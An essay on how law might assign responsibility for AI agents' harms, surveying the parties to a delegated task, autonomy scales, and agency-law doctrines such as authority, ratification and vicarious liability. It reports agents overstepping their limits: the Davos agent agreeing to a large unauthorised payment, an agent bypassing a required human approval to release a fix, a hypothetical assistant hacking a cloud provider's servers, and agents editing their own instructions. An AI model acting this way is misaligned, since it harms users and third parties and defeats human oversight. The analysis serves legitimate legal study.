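# Levels of AI agent autonomy and the thresholds at which developers and deployers become accountable

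## The parties to a delegated task and the duties the law can place on them

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans steps and takes actions towards a goal someone has set. Unlike a chatbot, which gives its user the text of an email, an agent can send the email and act on the reply, with little or no human involvement at each step. Several companies usually help build and run an agent. When it causes a loss, courts and legislators have to decide who is responsible and who should have taken precautions. Their decisions depend largely on how much the people involved left the agent to act on its own.

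In January 2026 Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny San Francisco technology startup, asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum, the annual gathering of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from that March, the agent searched the internet while he slept for people connected with the event, texted them, and tried to negotiate a slot or at least coffee with people he wanted to meet. A long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland succeeded. But the agent had also agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend.

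In *Acting with AI*, a paper on tort law (the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract), Yao (2026) attributes the difficulty to the fact that Heyneman had authorised the agent to arrange access to Davos but had not authorised a large payment. Whether the agreement still bound him depends on agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another.

It is not entirely clear what went wrong. Andrew Lee, whose company built the agent, said such trouble can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions (CBS News, *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*). Neither news report prints the prompt, so readers cannot tell whether the agent ignored a clear limit or picked one of two incompatible orders. That difference matters a good deal in deciding who should pay.

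### The chain of parties

Heyneman dealt with a single product, Tasklet, but other companies were involved in providing it. In the spring of 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than 20 members of the country's legal community to discuss who is responsible when an agent does harm. Its subsequent discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), identifies the parties involved and what each controls.

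The model developer trains the underlying AI model. Lee says in *Three Kinds of Software Survive*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that his company built Tasklet mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, though the news reports do not name the model that handled the Davos request. Tool providers supply the software that the agent calls on, such as a web search or a messaging service. The system provider, here Lee's startup Shortwave, builds the agent from a model, tools and instructions. A deployer is an organisation that uses an agent for its own purposes, and the user is the person who gives it a task. Third parties are people the agent affects who have no contract with anyone behind it.

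The table below follows IMDA's account of control, with the last column fitted to a case like Heyneman's.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its training data and safety tests; little of the setting in which customers use the model | Training, built-in guardrails, the uses it permits | A general tendency to disregard instructions |
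| Tool provider | The requests that reach its tool, but not the wider task | How the tool works, access controls, limits on use | Misuse that is plain from the request itself |
| System provider | The design of the whole agent; less of what each customer will do with it | Standing instructions, choice of tools, approval steps, logs | Commitments that nobody approved |
| Deployer | Its own business, data and risks; little of the model's workings | Which jobs the agent does, what it can reach, who oversees it | Use of the agent for unsuitable jobs |
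| User | The task and its context; often only the result | The request, the limits in it, any approvals | Vague or contradictory instructions |
| Third party | Its own dealings with the agent | Almost nothing in the system | Some harm to itself, through its own checks and security |

Parties at the top of the table have the most control over the agent's basic behaviour, while those near the bottom know the most about the particular job. For example, a model developer cannot anticipate every request for a speaking slot, and a startup founder cannot retrain a model. IMDA treats this mismatch as a main reason why responsibility is hard to divide.

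The mismatch is less of an excuse for the system provider. Shortwave did not need to know about Davos to require human approval before an agent committed its user to a payment. A spending limit on a bank card would not have helped, because according to the published account the agent promised the money in conversation but did not pay it. Someone would have had to check the messages before they were sent.

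The categories overlap, too. A model developer that sells its own agent is also the system provider, and a firm that builds an agent for its own staff is both system provider and deployer. Individuals can also be hard to classify. IMDA's group discussed whether a hypothetical consumer who set her agent's goals and limits was a deployer, and decided to keep her as a user. The group noted that this fits the EU's AI Act, which does not count people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional activity. Heyneman's case is less clear, since a founder who wants a platform at Davos is probably there on business. If a statute places duties only on deployers, he has duties under it only if he is classified as one.

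### Autonomy, capability and permission

Discussions of responsibility often confuse three properties of an agent: autonomy, capability and permission. Autonomy is how far its makers designed it to operate without human involvement. Heyneman's agent, for example, got from request to agreement overnight without anyone approving a step. Capability is what the agent can do, regardless of what anyone permits. A model that can negotiate in writing keeps that skill when its user disconnects the messaging service. Permission is what the agent is both allowed and technically able to access and change. For example, a user might let it read a mailbox but not send from it.

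Each can change without the others changing. The Star reports that Lee advises letting a bot draft any number of emails but preventing it from sending one without checking first. This adds an approval step, where the agent must wait for a human to allow an action, without changing the agent's capability.

Permission needs the most care, because a limit can exist on paper without any mechanism behind it. The documentation that Tasklet published as of late November 2026 contains both sorts of limit. Users choose which tools each agent may use on a connected account, and the agent has to request approval for a tool they have not switched on. Payment cards work differently. The agent has instructions to obtain approval before it uses a saved card, but the documentation is frank that this depends on the agent following them, with no enforced approval for each purchase and no spending limit. (These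 are the terms ten months after Davos, so they are no guide to the settings Heyneman had.)

A member of IMDA's group described a real case in which an agent bypassed an approval requirement. The agent had fixed a bug in a company's software, and the head of engineering was supposed to authorise the fix before it went into the live product. He was off work in another time zone and nobody could reach him, so the agent found a way round the requirement and released the fix. A company's statement that its agent "requires approval" therefore leaves open whether the agent can proceed without it. For a court, a written limit is decent evidence of what someone authorised, but much weaker evidence that anyone took adequate care to stop the agent from exceeding it.

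### Duties before harm and liability after it

Some legal duties apply whether or not anything goes wrong. California's SB 53, which Yao cites, requires developers of the most advanced models to maintain safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Other rules determine who pays after someone suffers a loss. IMDA's group worked through a hypothetical case, harsher than Heyneman's, that illustrates both kinds of rule.

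Alice uses a general-purpose assistant from Company Y. She tells it to ask her before it buys anything, opens sensitive data she has not cleared or does anything high-impact. Then she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Her details are in a document stored with a cloud company, Z, whose servers are down for maintenance. In its written reasoning, the agent classes a break-in as a high-impact action, but also concludes that Alice is asleep and the class might fill up. It hacks Z's servers, which prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents. Some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

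First, testing could have helped. The model developer could have evaluated how reliably its model follows instructions and refuses illegal acts. Y could have tested the finished agent on the same points and added safeguards if the results were poor. Neither test replaces the other, because the developer never sees the memory, tools and outside systems that Y attaches to the model.

Disclosure means passing test results to the people further down the chain. A developer might tell Y how often its model actually stops for human confirmation, and Y might explain this to Alice in plain terms. In the hypothetical, Y instead gave her a term stating that the agent may sometimes take unexpected actions and that she remained responsible for them. That is closer to a disclaimer, and members of the group worried that the user would end up with all the risk if every company in the chain wrote one. Singapore,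 like some other countries, restricts such terms by statute in certain cases.

Oversight means that a person can watch the agent, approve its steps or halt it. Y can build the controls, but somebody has to use them. The group doubted that a lay user should have to monitor a general-purpose assistant constantly. One suggestion was to require human authorisation only for significant decisions and let routine, low-risk steps run with monitoring.

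After the harm, contracts can settle some of the losses between the companies that signed them. They do little for the people whose documents leaked, because ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it. Anyone else must usually rely on tort law or a statute.

Negligence makes someone liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard that duty required, and so caused a loss of a reasonably foreseeable type.

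Strict liability makes a defendant liable for harm without proof of carelessness. The claimant must still prove that the defendant's product or activity caused the damage and, in a product case, that the product was defective.

Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for another's wrong, as when an employer is liable for a wrong an employee commits within the scope of the job. It generally does not apply to someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies the result but leaves the method to the contractor.

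Z and its customers would face several difficulties in a negligence claim. IMDA's group doubted that Y's relationship with them was close enough to create a duty of care, because a duty that wide might amount to one owed to the world at large. Foreseeability is, in principle, less of an obstacle than it looks, because a defendant need only have been able to foresee the type of harm, not how it happened. A company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts may never have imagined theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might lose people money. It is harder to argue that a break-in at a data centre is a foreseeable type of harm from an assistant that books restaurants. The claimants would then have to prove whose failing caused the harm (the model's training, Y's design or Alice's wording), largely from technical records that the companies hold.

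The agent might also have hacked Z even though everyone took reasonable care. The victims would then have no claim in negligence. Strict liability would give them one if the law extended it to agents, but the group disagreed on whether it should. Some members valued the quicker compensation. Others feared open-ended liability and thought it wrong to treat a company that had invested in safeguards like one that had not.

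Vicarious liability applies to AI agents only by analogy, because an agent is not a legal person and cannot itself commit a wrong for which someone else is liable. Yao applies the analogy to the Davos case, comparing a user who sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent with a client who hires an independent contractor. On this view, the user should not automatically be responsible. If the agent could negotiate and agree to payment terms without spending caps, limits on its authority or a confirmation step, the developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable for failing to constrain it. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts, a court might hold him liable for part of the loss. This division seems sensible, but a victim cannot sue an AI agent as they could a human contractor. If the user is not liable, the victim can therefore be compensated only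 if some company is.

IMDA's group generally thought that a party falls short of reasonable care if it has insufficient safeguards in the area it controls. Failing to test a system beforehand can therefore become evidence in a lawsuit, even where no statute required the test.

### Why the law needs a trigger

Heyneman handed over the whole negotiation. He could have delegated less by asking only for a list of contacts, for draft messages, or for messages to be sent once he had read them. Several published scales try to grade these degrees of delegation. A legal duty, by contrast, usually either applies or does not. For example, a company is either required to test its agent before selling it or not, and a victim either has to prove carelessness or does not.

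Negligence is more flexible, because what counts as reasonable care varies with the circumstances and courts can divide a loss between several parties. But a court must first find that a duty existed. The flexibility also means that a company learns exactly what reasonable care required only when a judge rules on it after the harm.

California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves solely on the ground that the system acted autonomously. As Yao points out, this does not settle how to divide responsibility among these parties. It also does not specify how autonomous a system must be, on a range from drafting a message to closing a deal, before its developer or deployer should take on duties that makers of ordinary software do not have.

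That requires a threshold, or trigger, which is a fact about a system, its use or its maker that puts a legal duty into effect. Three properties of an agent's behaviour could serve as thresholds. Long-horizon planning is the ability to break a goal into steps and carry them out over a task that would take a skilled person a long time. Self-directed tool use means the agent itself selects the software and services it acts through. Goal formation means the agent adopts aims or subgoals that no human gave it.

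## Scales that grade an agent's autonomy

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) began the practice of grading automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which set out ten levels for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Researchers have since adapted the idea to cars and, in the past few years, to AI agents.

### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade an agent by the role its design leaves to the user. They illustrate the levels with an imaginary agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents on the user's computer. At every level, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

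| Level | User's role | Who plans | How the user can take control | What the agent may do unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Runs the whole job throughout | Make suggestions, but act on none without approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both; the user can edit the agent's draft plan | Can take over the agent's work at any time | Get on with its own share of the tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, after hearing the user's views | Can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over | Long stretches of work, consulting the user along the way |
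| 4 | Approver | The agent; the user sees the plan but gives no feedback on it | Can refuse an approval or withhold a password | Everything except actions that need approval and obstacles it cannot get past |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Has only an emergency off-switch | Everything |

At level 1, the user decides to look for reports before opening any data, and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, they split the work, so the user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis. If the agent hits a paywall, the user decides whether the article is worth getting. At level 3, the user might object to analysing any data before seeing the research questions, and the agent then revises its plan. At level 4, the agent picks its own datasets and asks the user only for a password or a decision that the user reserved in advance. At level 5, the user just receives a finished report.

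Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent does most of the work at both. Before writing up its findings, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent would choose a short bulleted document itself and ask only for approval. A court might reasonably consider this difference, since someone who helped shape a decision seems more responsible for it than someone who could only veto it.

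The levels describe an agent's design, so a user's inattention does not change its level. Heyneman's agent negotiated over Davos while he slept, but it would be a level 5 agent only if its makers had given him no way to intervene other than switching it off.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that the company building an agent can choose its autonomy separately from its capability. The five versions of their research agent have the same model, tools and environment, and differ only in how they involve the user. An agent that can only use a calculator can still be highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching, while an agent with many powerful tools can be less autonomous if it keeps checking in with its user.

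Whether autonomy is a choice matters for liability. If it is, a system provider cannot excuse its agent's independence as a by-product of a better model, because someone decided to let the agent act without asking.

The claim is more convincing for reducing autonomy than for increasing it. A provider can make even a very capable agent stop before every step. But a level 4 agent is supposed to stop only before consequential actions, and Feng and colleagues say it is an open question how an agent can reliably identify them. If the provider leaves this to the agent's judgement, whether it asks the user depends on its capability. A fixed rule enforced outside the model avoids this problem, but only for actions the rule's writers anticipated.

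### Scales built on other quantities

In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) connect autonomy to capability much more closely. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) Their six levels start with no AI, and the AI then becomes a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally an agent. For each level, they estimate how capable an AI must be before people are likely to use it that way successfully. They predicted that full autonomy would probably need a system better than nearly all skilled humans.

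They write that higher levels of autonomy are "unlocked" by progress in capability, but that designers may still prefer a lower level for safety, teaching or enjoyment. Both groups therefore agree that a capable system can run at low autonomy. They differ more over weak systems, because Feng and colleagues call the lone calculator agent highly autonomous.

The two scales also use the same words for different things. The "consultant" in Morris and colleagues' scale is the AI, which a person calls in when needed, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale it is the user. At the top level, Morris and colleagues expect a fully autonomous AI to know when to consult humans, while Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent has no means of doing so. A statute that referred to "level 5 autonomy" without naming the scale would therefore be close to meaningless.

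*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the 0-to-5 scale of automation used for cars. An agent at level 2 handles well-defined subtasks alone, like a robot vacuum cleaner that maps and cleans a room but needs help with a new obstacle. At level 3, the agent must also decide when to hand control back. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself but calls the surgeon if the wound bleeds unexpectedly. Level 4 agents work continuously unless a human overrides them, and level 5 agents need no oversight.

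In the laboratory study *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), including Mirsky, gave agents email accounts, unrestricted access to a computer's command line and no limits on their use of tools. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The group placed the agents at only level 2 on Mirsky's scale, because the agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners. People also initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions, which gives some further support for a low grade. But if legal duties rose with Mirsky's levels, an agent with sound judgement would attract heavier duties than a reckless one with the same access. Mirsky's scale comes from a paper about when a machine should refuse an order, and was not designed to set legal duties.

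Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) doubt that one number is enough to describe an agent. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grades autonomy from A.0 to A.5 and separately grades an agent's effect on its surroundings (efficacy), the complexity of the goals it can pursue and the range of tasks it can do. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets A.3 for autonomy. So does Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, when it has tools such as a web browser. But AlphaGo scores 1 out of 5 for efficacy, because it can affect only a game, while Claude scores 3.

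Their efficacy score combines the size of an agent's impact with the type of environment: simulated, "mediated" or physical. In a mediated environment the agent affects the world only through human intermediaries, and in a physical one it handles tangible objects. This leaves a gap for software agents. An agent that transfers money or deletes a customer's files fits neither description, because it needs no human intermediary and touches no object, yet it can cause the kinds of loss that end up in court.

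Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, use a scale on which autonomy rises as the user provides less input and the developers write less of the agent's code. They stress that people cede more control to a system as it becomes more autonomous.

A fifth approach grades how much autonomy a system is permitted. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for the oil company ExxonMobil that gives every system two grades. The capability level, from C1 to C5, records what the system could do and sets a ceiling on its permitted autonomy. Reviewers then consider the risks and choose an Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, at or below that ceiling. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the system needs redesigning.

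At A1 a person uses the agent for one bounded task at a time, and at A2 it only gives advice. An A3 agent acts, but a person must approve each action unless it is reversible or the company has another way to limit the damage. At A4 people set the goal and the limits in advance and do not supervise the steps, even irreversible ones. At A5 they set only general policies.

The company used the framework on an agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Reviewers rated it C4 but allowed it only A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other systems that use the data. Another system answers engineers' questions about oil wells, drawing on about 20,000 field reports a year. It could operate at A3, but the company allows it only to advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues criticize the five user roles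 for lacking a method to assess either an agent's capability or the consequences of giving it a particular level.

### One coding agent, five grades

Suppose a software company has an agent that fixes bugs. When a programmer assigns it a bug report, the agent plans the fix, edits the code, tests it and saves the changes to the company's repository without asking. A programmer must approve the fix before it goes into the live product. The agent asks for help if it lacks a password, and anyone on the team can stop it. It is an excellent programmer but does not reliably notice when a fix is more than it can handle.

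None of the researchers graded this agent. Applying their definitions gives roughly the following.

| Scale | Grade | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 4 of 5 | It contacts the user only for approval or when stuck |
| Morris and colleagues | 2 or 4 of 5 | It works only when a person calls on it (2), but then drives the work itself (4) |
| Mirsky | 2 of 5 | It does not reliably know when to hand over |
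| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 of 5 | It does most of the work, but a person makes the critical decision |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3 of 5, with capability C4 | A person approves the release, and the other changes are reversible |

The scale by Morris and colleagues gives a split result partly because it dates from 2023. It lists programming with a code-generating model as an example of level 2, but at that time such models mostly supplied pieces of code on request. The A3 grade is the most certain in the table because Zheng and colleagues name saving code to a repository as a reversible action.

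If the company removed the approval step, repairs would go straight into the live product. This would be a serious change for customers who depend on the product. It would move the agent from A3 to A4 on the permission scale, and probably from A.3 to A.4 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. But the agent would stay at 2 on Mirsky's scale, because its judgement would not change. It would arguably stay at 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because it would still ask its user for a password when it needs one. A law that relied on Mirsky's scale or Feng and colleagues' could therefore miss the change.

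Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, use the five user roles alongside other tests to sort agents by risk. They treat levels 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium and 5 as high. They also score twelve features, such as the sensitivity of the data and whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions, and a single high score puts the whole system in the high-risk tier. In one of their examples, a typical decision-support system is only at level 1 or 2 but falls in the high-risk tier because it may handle regulated medical or financial data. They expect a coding assistant to fall in that tier whenever it has access to live systems. The bug-fixing agent's access could therefore affect its risk tier more than its level of autonomy does.

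### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest using their levels in autonomy certificates. An outside body would issue an agent with a digital certificate that records the highest level at which the agent may operate. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

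To get a certificate, the company that built the agent would submit a working copy and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. The autonomy case is based on the safety cases that companies use to argue that a system is safe in a particular setting. The issuer would run private tests, then either grant the certificate or request changes to the agent or the argument.

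The certificate would cover only one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and a change to any of these could invalidate it. For instance, if the agent gained a tool for altering a database, it should seek approval in new situations. The company would then have to apply again, though a minor update could be processed faster.

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", which assigns an agent's level by the least help it needs to reach a chosen success rate on a set of tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks with no help, and if it reaches that rate, it counts as level 5. If not, it tries again with a stand-by user who only approves or refuses, as at level 4, and then with more help each round until it reaches the rate. Placing an agent at level 1 this way would take five rounds, so testers could begin at the level they expect.

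This test does not fit the definition of autonomy very well. It measures how much help an agent needs, which depends largely on its capability, but the certificate is meant to record how much the agent involves its user. An agent that never consults anyone and often gets things wrong would fail the first round, so it could not count as level 5 even though nobody supervises it. An issuer would have to check separately what the agent does when nobody offers help, including whether it waits.

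### The scales as legal triggers

Feng and colleagues offer their levels as descriptions to help designers, not as legal thresholds. A legislator might well use a numbered scale to set a threshold anyway, which would create several difficulties.

An agent has no single level of autonomy. A bug-fixing agent, for example, may edit code freely but wait for approval before a release. A certificate that states only the agent's maximum level is simple to administer, but it would treat an agent that tidies files unsupervised much like one that issues refunds unsupervised. Morris and colleagues accept that a system may have different levels in different circumstances, and Zheng and colleagues would let individual workflows advance separately. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which depends on the agent's design, from whether anyone can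 undo it, which depends on the action itself. A legal duty could therefore apply to irreversible actions taken without approval, whatever the agent's overall grade.

Feng and colleagues question their own distinction between levels 4 and 5. They compare a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a level 4 agent that can do so once its user clicks "approve", and conclude that the risks are similar. If so, a law that imposed heavy duties only at level 5 would give companies a reason to add an approval button to avoid them. The protection from that button depends on whether users read what they approve.

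Another difficulty is that a customer may change an agent's settings and run it at a different level of autonomy from the one its provider tested. Liu and colleagues list modes that bypass permission checks among the risks of coding assistants, and advise reassessing an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise say that an agent's profile can change a good deal with its deployment. Reassessment is sensible advice for a company's risk department, but it doesn't settle whether the provider that offered the setting or the customer that switched it on is accountable for the change. Feng and colleagues also don't say whether a customer's change of settings would void a certificate.

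Sometimes an agent changes without anyone deciding to change it. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, the agents could edit the files containing their own operating instructions, which the software fed back to the model at every turn. Prompts are part of what a certificate covers, so such an agent could invalidate its own certificate in the middle of a job.

Another problem is that a low level does not guarantee human control. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, so an agent at level 1 may take all its orders from another agent, with no person involved. They include AI users intentionally, because they want certificates to help engineers combine agents that work well together.

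Both corporate frameworks grade the whole system, but in different ways. Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the highest risk tier of any member, while Zheng and colleagues assess what the members can do in combination. Each component of ExxonMobil's data-repair system rated only C3, but together they could find a gap, diagnose the cause and fix it, so the system rated C4. Zheng and colleagues' method seems better for legal purposes, since a company could otherwise keep a system's grade down by dividing one powerful agent into several weaker ones.

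Finally, Liu and colleagues concede that different people may score the same agent differently. Their own paper is slightly inconsistent, since one table expects simple code-completion tools to be low risk but the worked example rates one as medium. There is also no settled definition of the agents being graded. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI's definition emphasises accomplishing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasises a model directing its own processes and use of tools.

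The permission scale has a particular weakness as a trigger, because the organisation picks its own level. Zheng and colleagues define the level by how much accountability the organisation is willing to accept, and a legislator would be unlikely to let a company choose its own duties. But the record of that choice could be useful evidence in a negligence claim. If a company's reviewers approved an agent only for level A3, and its staff then let the agent run unsupervised, the claimant could show that the company had identified a precaution and failed to take it.

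## How agency law binds the person who delegates

The autonomy scales are recent and have no legal force of their own. Over centuries, courts developed rules for people who delegate work to others, and those rules make up much of agency law. The person who delegates is called the principal.

American lawyers usually begin with the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practitioners, summarised the case law. It is not a statute, but courts rely on it heavily. Under its commentary, a computer program can be neither principal nor agent, and programs are "at present" instruments of the people who use them. Kolt (2026) observes in *Governing AI Agents* that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule, and that scholars have long argued on both sides. Agency law therefore applies to AI agents mainly by analogy.

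### Authority to make a contract

A human agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated. This includes implied authority to take the steps the job normally needs, since nobody can spell out every one. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and wants it in an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, without mentioning cost. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, though the postal service would have charged $75. Given the urgency, the assistant probably had implied authority to choose the more expensive service.

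The Davos sponsorship is much harder to justify. Messaging strangers and proposing meetings are normal steps towards a speaking slot, but few assistants would think a request for a slot let them commit a tiny startup to $31,000, especially against instructions. Even if Heyneman's prompt was contradictory, a sensible human would have asked him what he meant, and Kolt notes that agency law sometimes obliges an agent to do so. Software may not "believe" anything, so a court would have to ask what a reasonable person with the same instructions would have understood. Heyneman would be in a weaker position if he had told the agent to get a slot at any price, since a principal who grants wide discretion is bound by reasonable uses of it.

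Apparent authority protects a third party when something the principal said or did leads them to reasonably believe that an agent has authority. For example, a company that gives someone the title of purchasing manager may have to honour an order it had privately forbidden. An agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

This is probably the organisers' better argument. Heyneman gave the agent the means to contact people for him and left it to negotiate. It is doubtful that a stranger could infer from this that the agent may spend $31,000, and there is little settled custom to go by. Much would depend on whether the messages looked as though Heyneman had typed them. If they did, the organisers might not need agency law, because contract law generally holds people to what they reasonably appear to have agreed. If the messages plainly came from an AI assistant, a careful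 businessman would have checked with Heyneman before treating so large a sum as settled.

A principal can ratify an unauthorised contract after it is made. If they learn the material facts and then accept the contract, or knowingly keep its benefits, it binds them as if they had authorised it from the start. They have to accept the whole transaction or none of it. Heyneman told the organisers he could not pay, and the nearly €4,000 he eventually paid to attend looks like a new, smaller deal. If he had said nothing and attended as a sponsor, he would probably have ratified the original contract. Some businesses choose to accept such deals. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices, and who honoured the quotes.

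When a human agent exceeds their authority, the disappointed third party can usually sue the agent, because someone who claims to act for another implicitly promises that they have authority to do so. A human agent who conceals that there is a principal is also personally liable on the contract. Neither claim works against software. If the sponsorship deal does not bind Heyneman, the organisers have no contract claim against anyone, unless they can find one against a company that supplied the agent. (All this assumes that American law applies, and a court might well apply Swiss law to a contract with Swiss organisers.)

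### When software makes the deal

In the United States, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without human review. Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person, or with another electronic agent even if no human knew of the terms. The drafters thought of these programs as tools, and their commentary starts from the general rule that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results.

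Users may be more exposed to contract liability when the law refuses to treat software as an agent. A principal can object that an agent lacked authority, but cannot raise that objection about a tool such as a fax machine. If Heyneman's agent was merely a tool, the promise it sent was his own.

Section 14 only removes the objection that no human took part. Whether a message counts as a particular person's act is a separate issue under the statute. In their commentary, the drafters anticipated programs that act autonomously and not just automatically, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

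Someone whose software makes a very bad trade may also plead mistake, which normally requires proof that the other side knew about the mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a program's owner "knew". Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program that needed no human involvement. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside market prices, and new orders stopped coming in. B2C2's program then used a price its programmer had set for a nearly empty market. It sold ether for about ten bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate, to customers whose positions the exchange was automatically closing. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

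No human at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened, so the court, by a majority of four to one, looked at what the programmer had known and intended from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. The majority reasoned that the program was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same inputs, and so only carried out what he had already decided. He had set the fallback price as a precaution, not to exploit someone else's mistake. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract. The majority also thought that the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the contract.

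Jonathan Mance dissented, arguing that the test should be what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have recognised the error at once.

The majority's method would not work well for AI agents. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, its user did not write its rules, and presumably no engineer decided in advance how it should negotiate over Davos. A court may therefore find no person whose knowledge it can examine, and the side using the agent would then never "know" of the other side's mistake, however obvious. Mance's approach avoids this problem because the court only has to imagine a human in the agent's place. It would also stop a firm from gaining an advantage by replacing traders who notice errors with software that does not.

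### Employees, contractors and frolics

Wrongs such as libel or negligence raise a different problem, because the victim may never have chosen to deal with the agent. An employer's vicarious liability (*respondeat superior*) depends on its right to control how someone does the work. If a restaurant's employee carelessly knocks down a cyclist while delivering a meal, the restaurant is liable.

A restaurant is usually not liable for the bad driving of an independent courier who chooses the route and vehicle. But it may still be liable for its own carelessness, such as choosing a courier it knew to be dangerous, and the law does not let anyone delegate certain duties to a contractor.

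Even an employer is not vicariously liable when an employee goes on a "frolic". A driver who stops for a sandwich has made a minor detour and is still on the job, but if the driver takes the van to visit a friend in another city, the driver has abandoned the job and is solely liable for what happens there.

All these rules depend on control. The restaurant can tell its own driver, but not the courier, how to work, and it temporarily loses that control when the driver goes off on personal business (a "frolic").

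It is much less clear who controls a software agent, since the user, the system provider and the model developer each have some control. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that this breaks the two-party relationship that agency law assumes. Even outsiders can gain some control by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads.

Yao's comparison of Heyneman with a contractor's client is questionable, because the test for employment is the right to control, whether or not the employer uses it. A user who switches off an agent's approval setting had the right to control its methods and gave it up, and so looks more like a lax employer than a contractor's client. A user whose agent offers only an off-switch (level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale) looks more like the client. On this reading, the user's liability would depend partly on which controls the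 provider chose to build.

The control test can also reward bad behaviour. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that operators could avoid liability by failing to control their AI programs. A firm should not be able to reduce its liability by choosing an agent that publishes without asking over one that asks first.

Kolt would therefore divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Kolt also draws on the Restatement's rule that principals are liable for negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. This seems a better model than the employee–contractor distinction, because failing to control the agent can itself be the wrong. However, the harm must be foreseeable, and Kolt questions whether that requirement suits such unpredictable software.

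Courts identify a frolic partly by asking whether the employee was serving a personal purpose. Cheong and colleagues argue that this test makes little sense for AI agents, which have no personal motives and do not get tired or drunk.

*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968) suggests a test that courts could apply to an AI agent without looking for a motive. A drunken sailor returning to his ship at night opened valves on the dry dock where it lay, damaging both dock and ship. He was not serving his employer, the government, in any useful sense, but the court still held it liable because such accidents were characteristic of its activity. For an AI agent, a court would ask whether unauthorised promises are a characteristic risk of letting software negotiate, and they very plausibly are.

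### Early decisions on companies' software

Courts and tribunals have so far dealt more with chatbots and screening software than with agents like Heyneman's. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a passenger, Jake Moffatt, asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly replied that passengers could claim the reduction after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. Desai and Riedl recount that the airline denied liability for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives" and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

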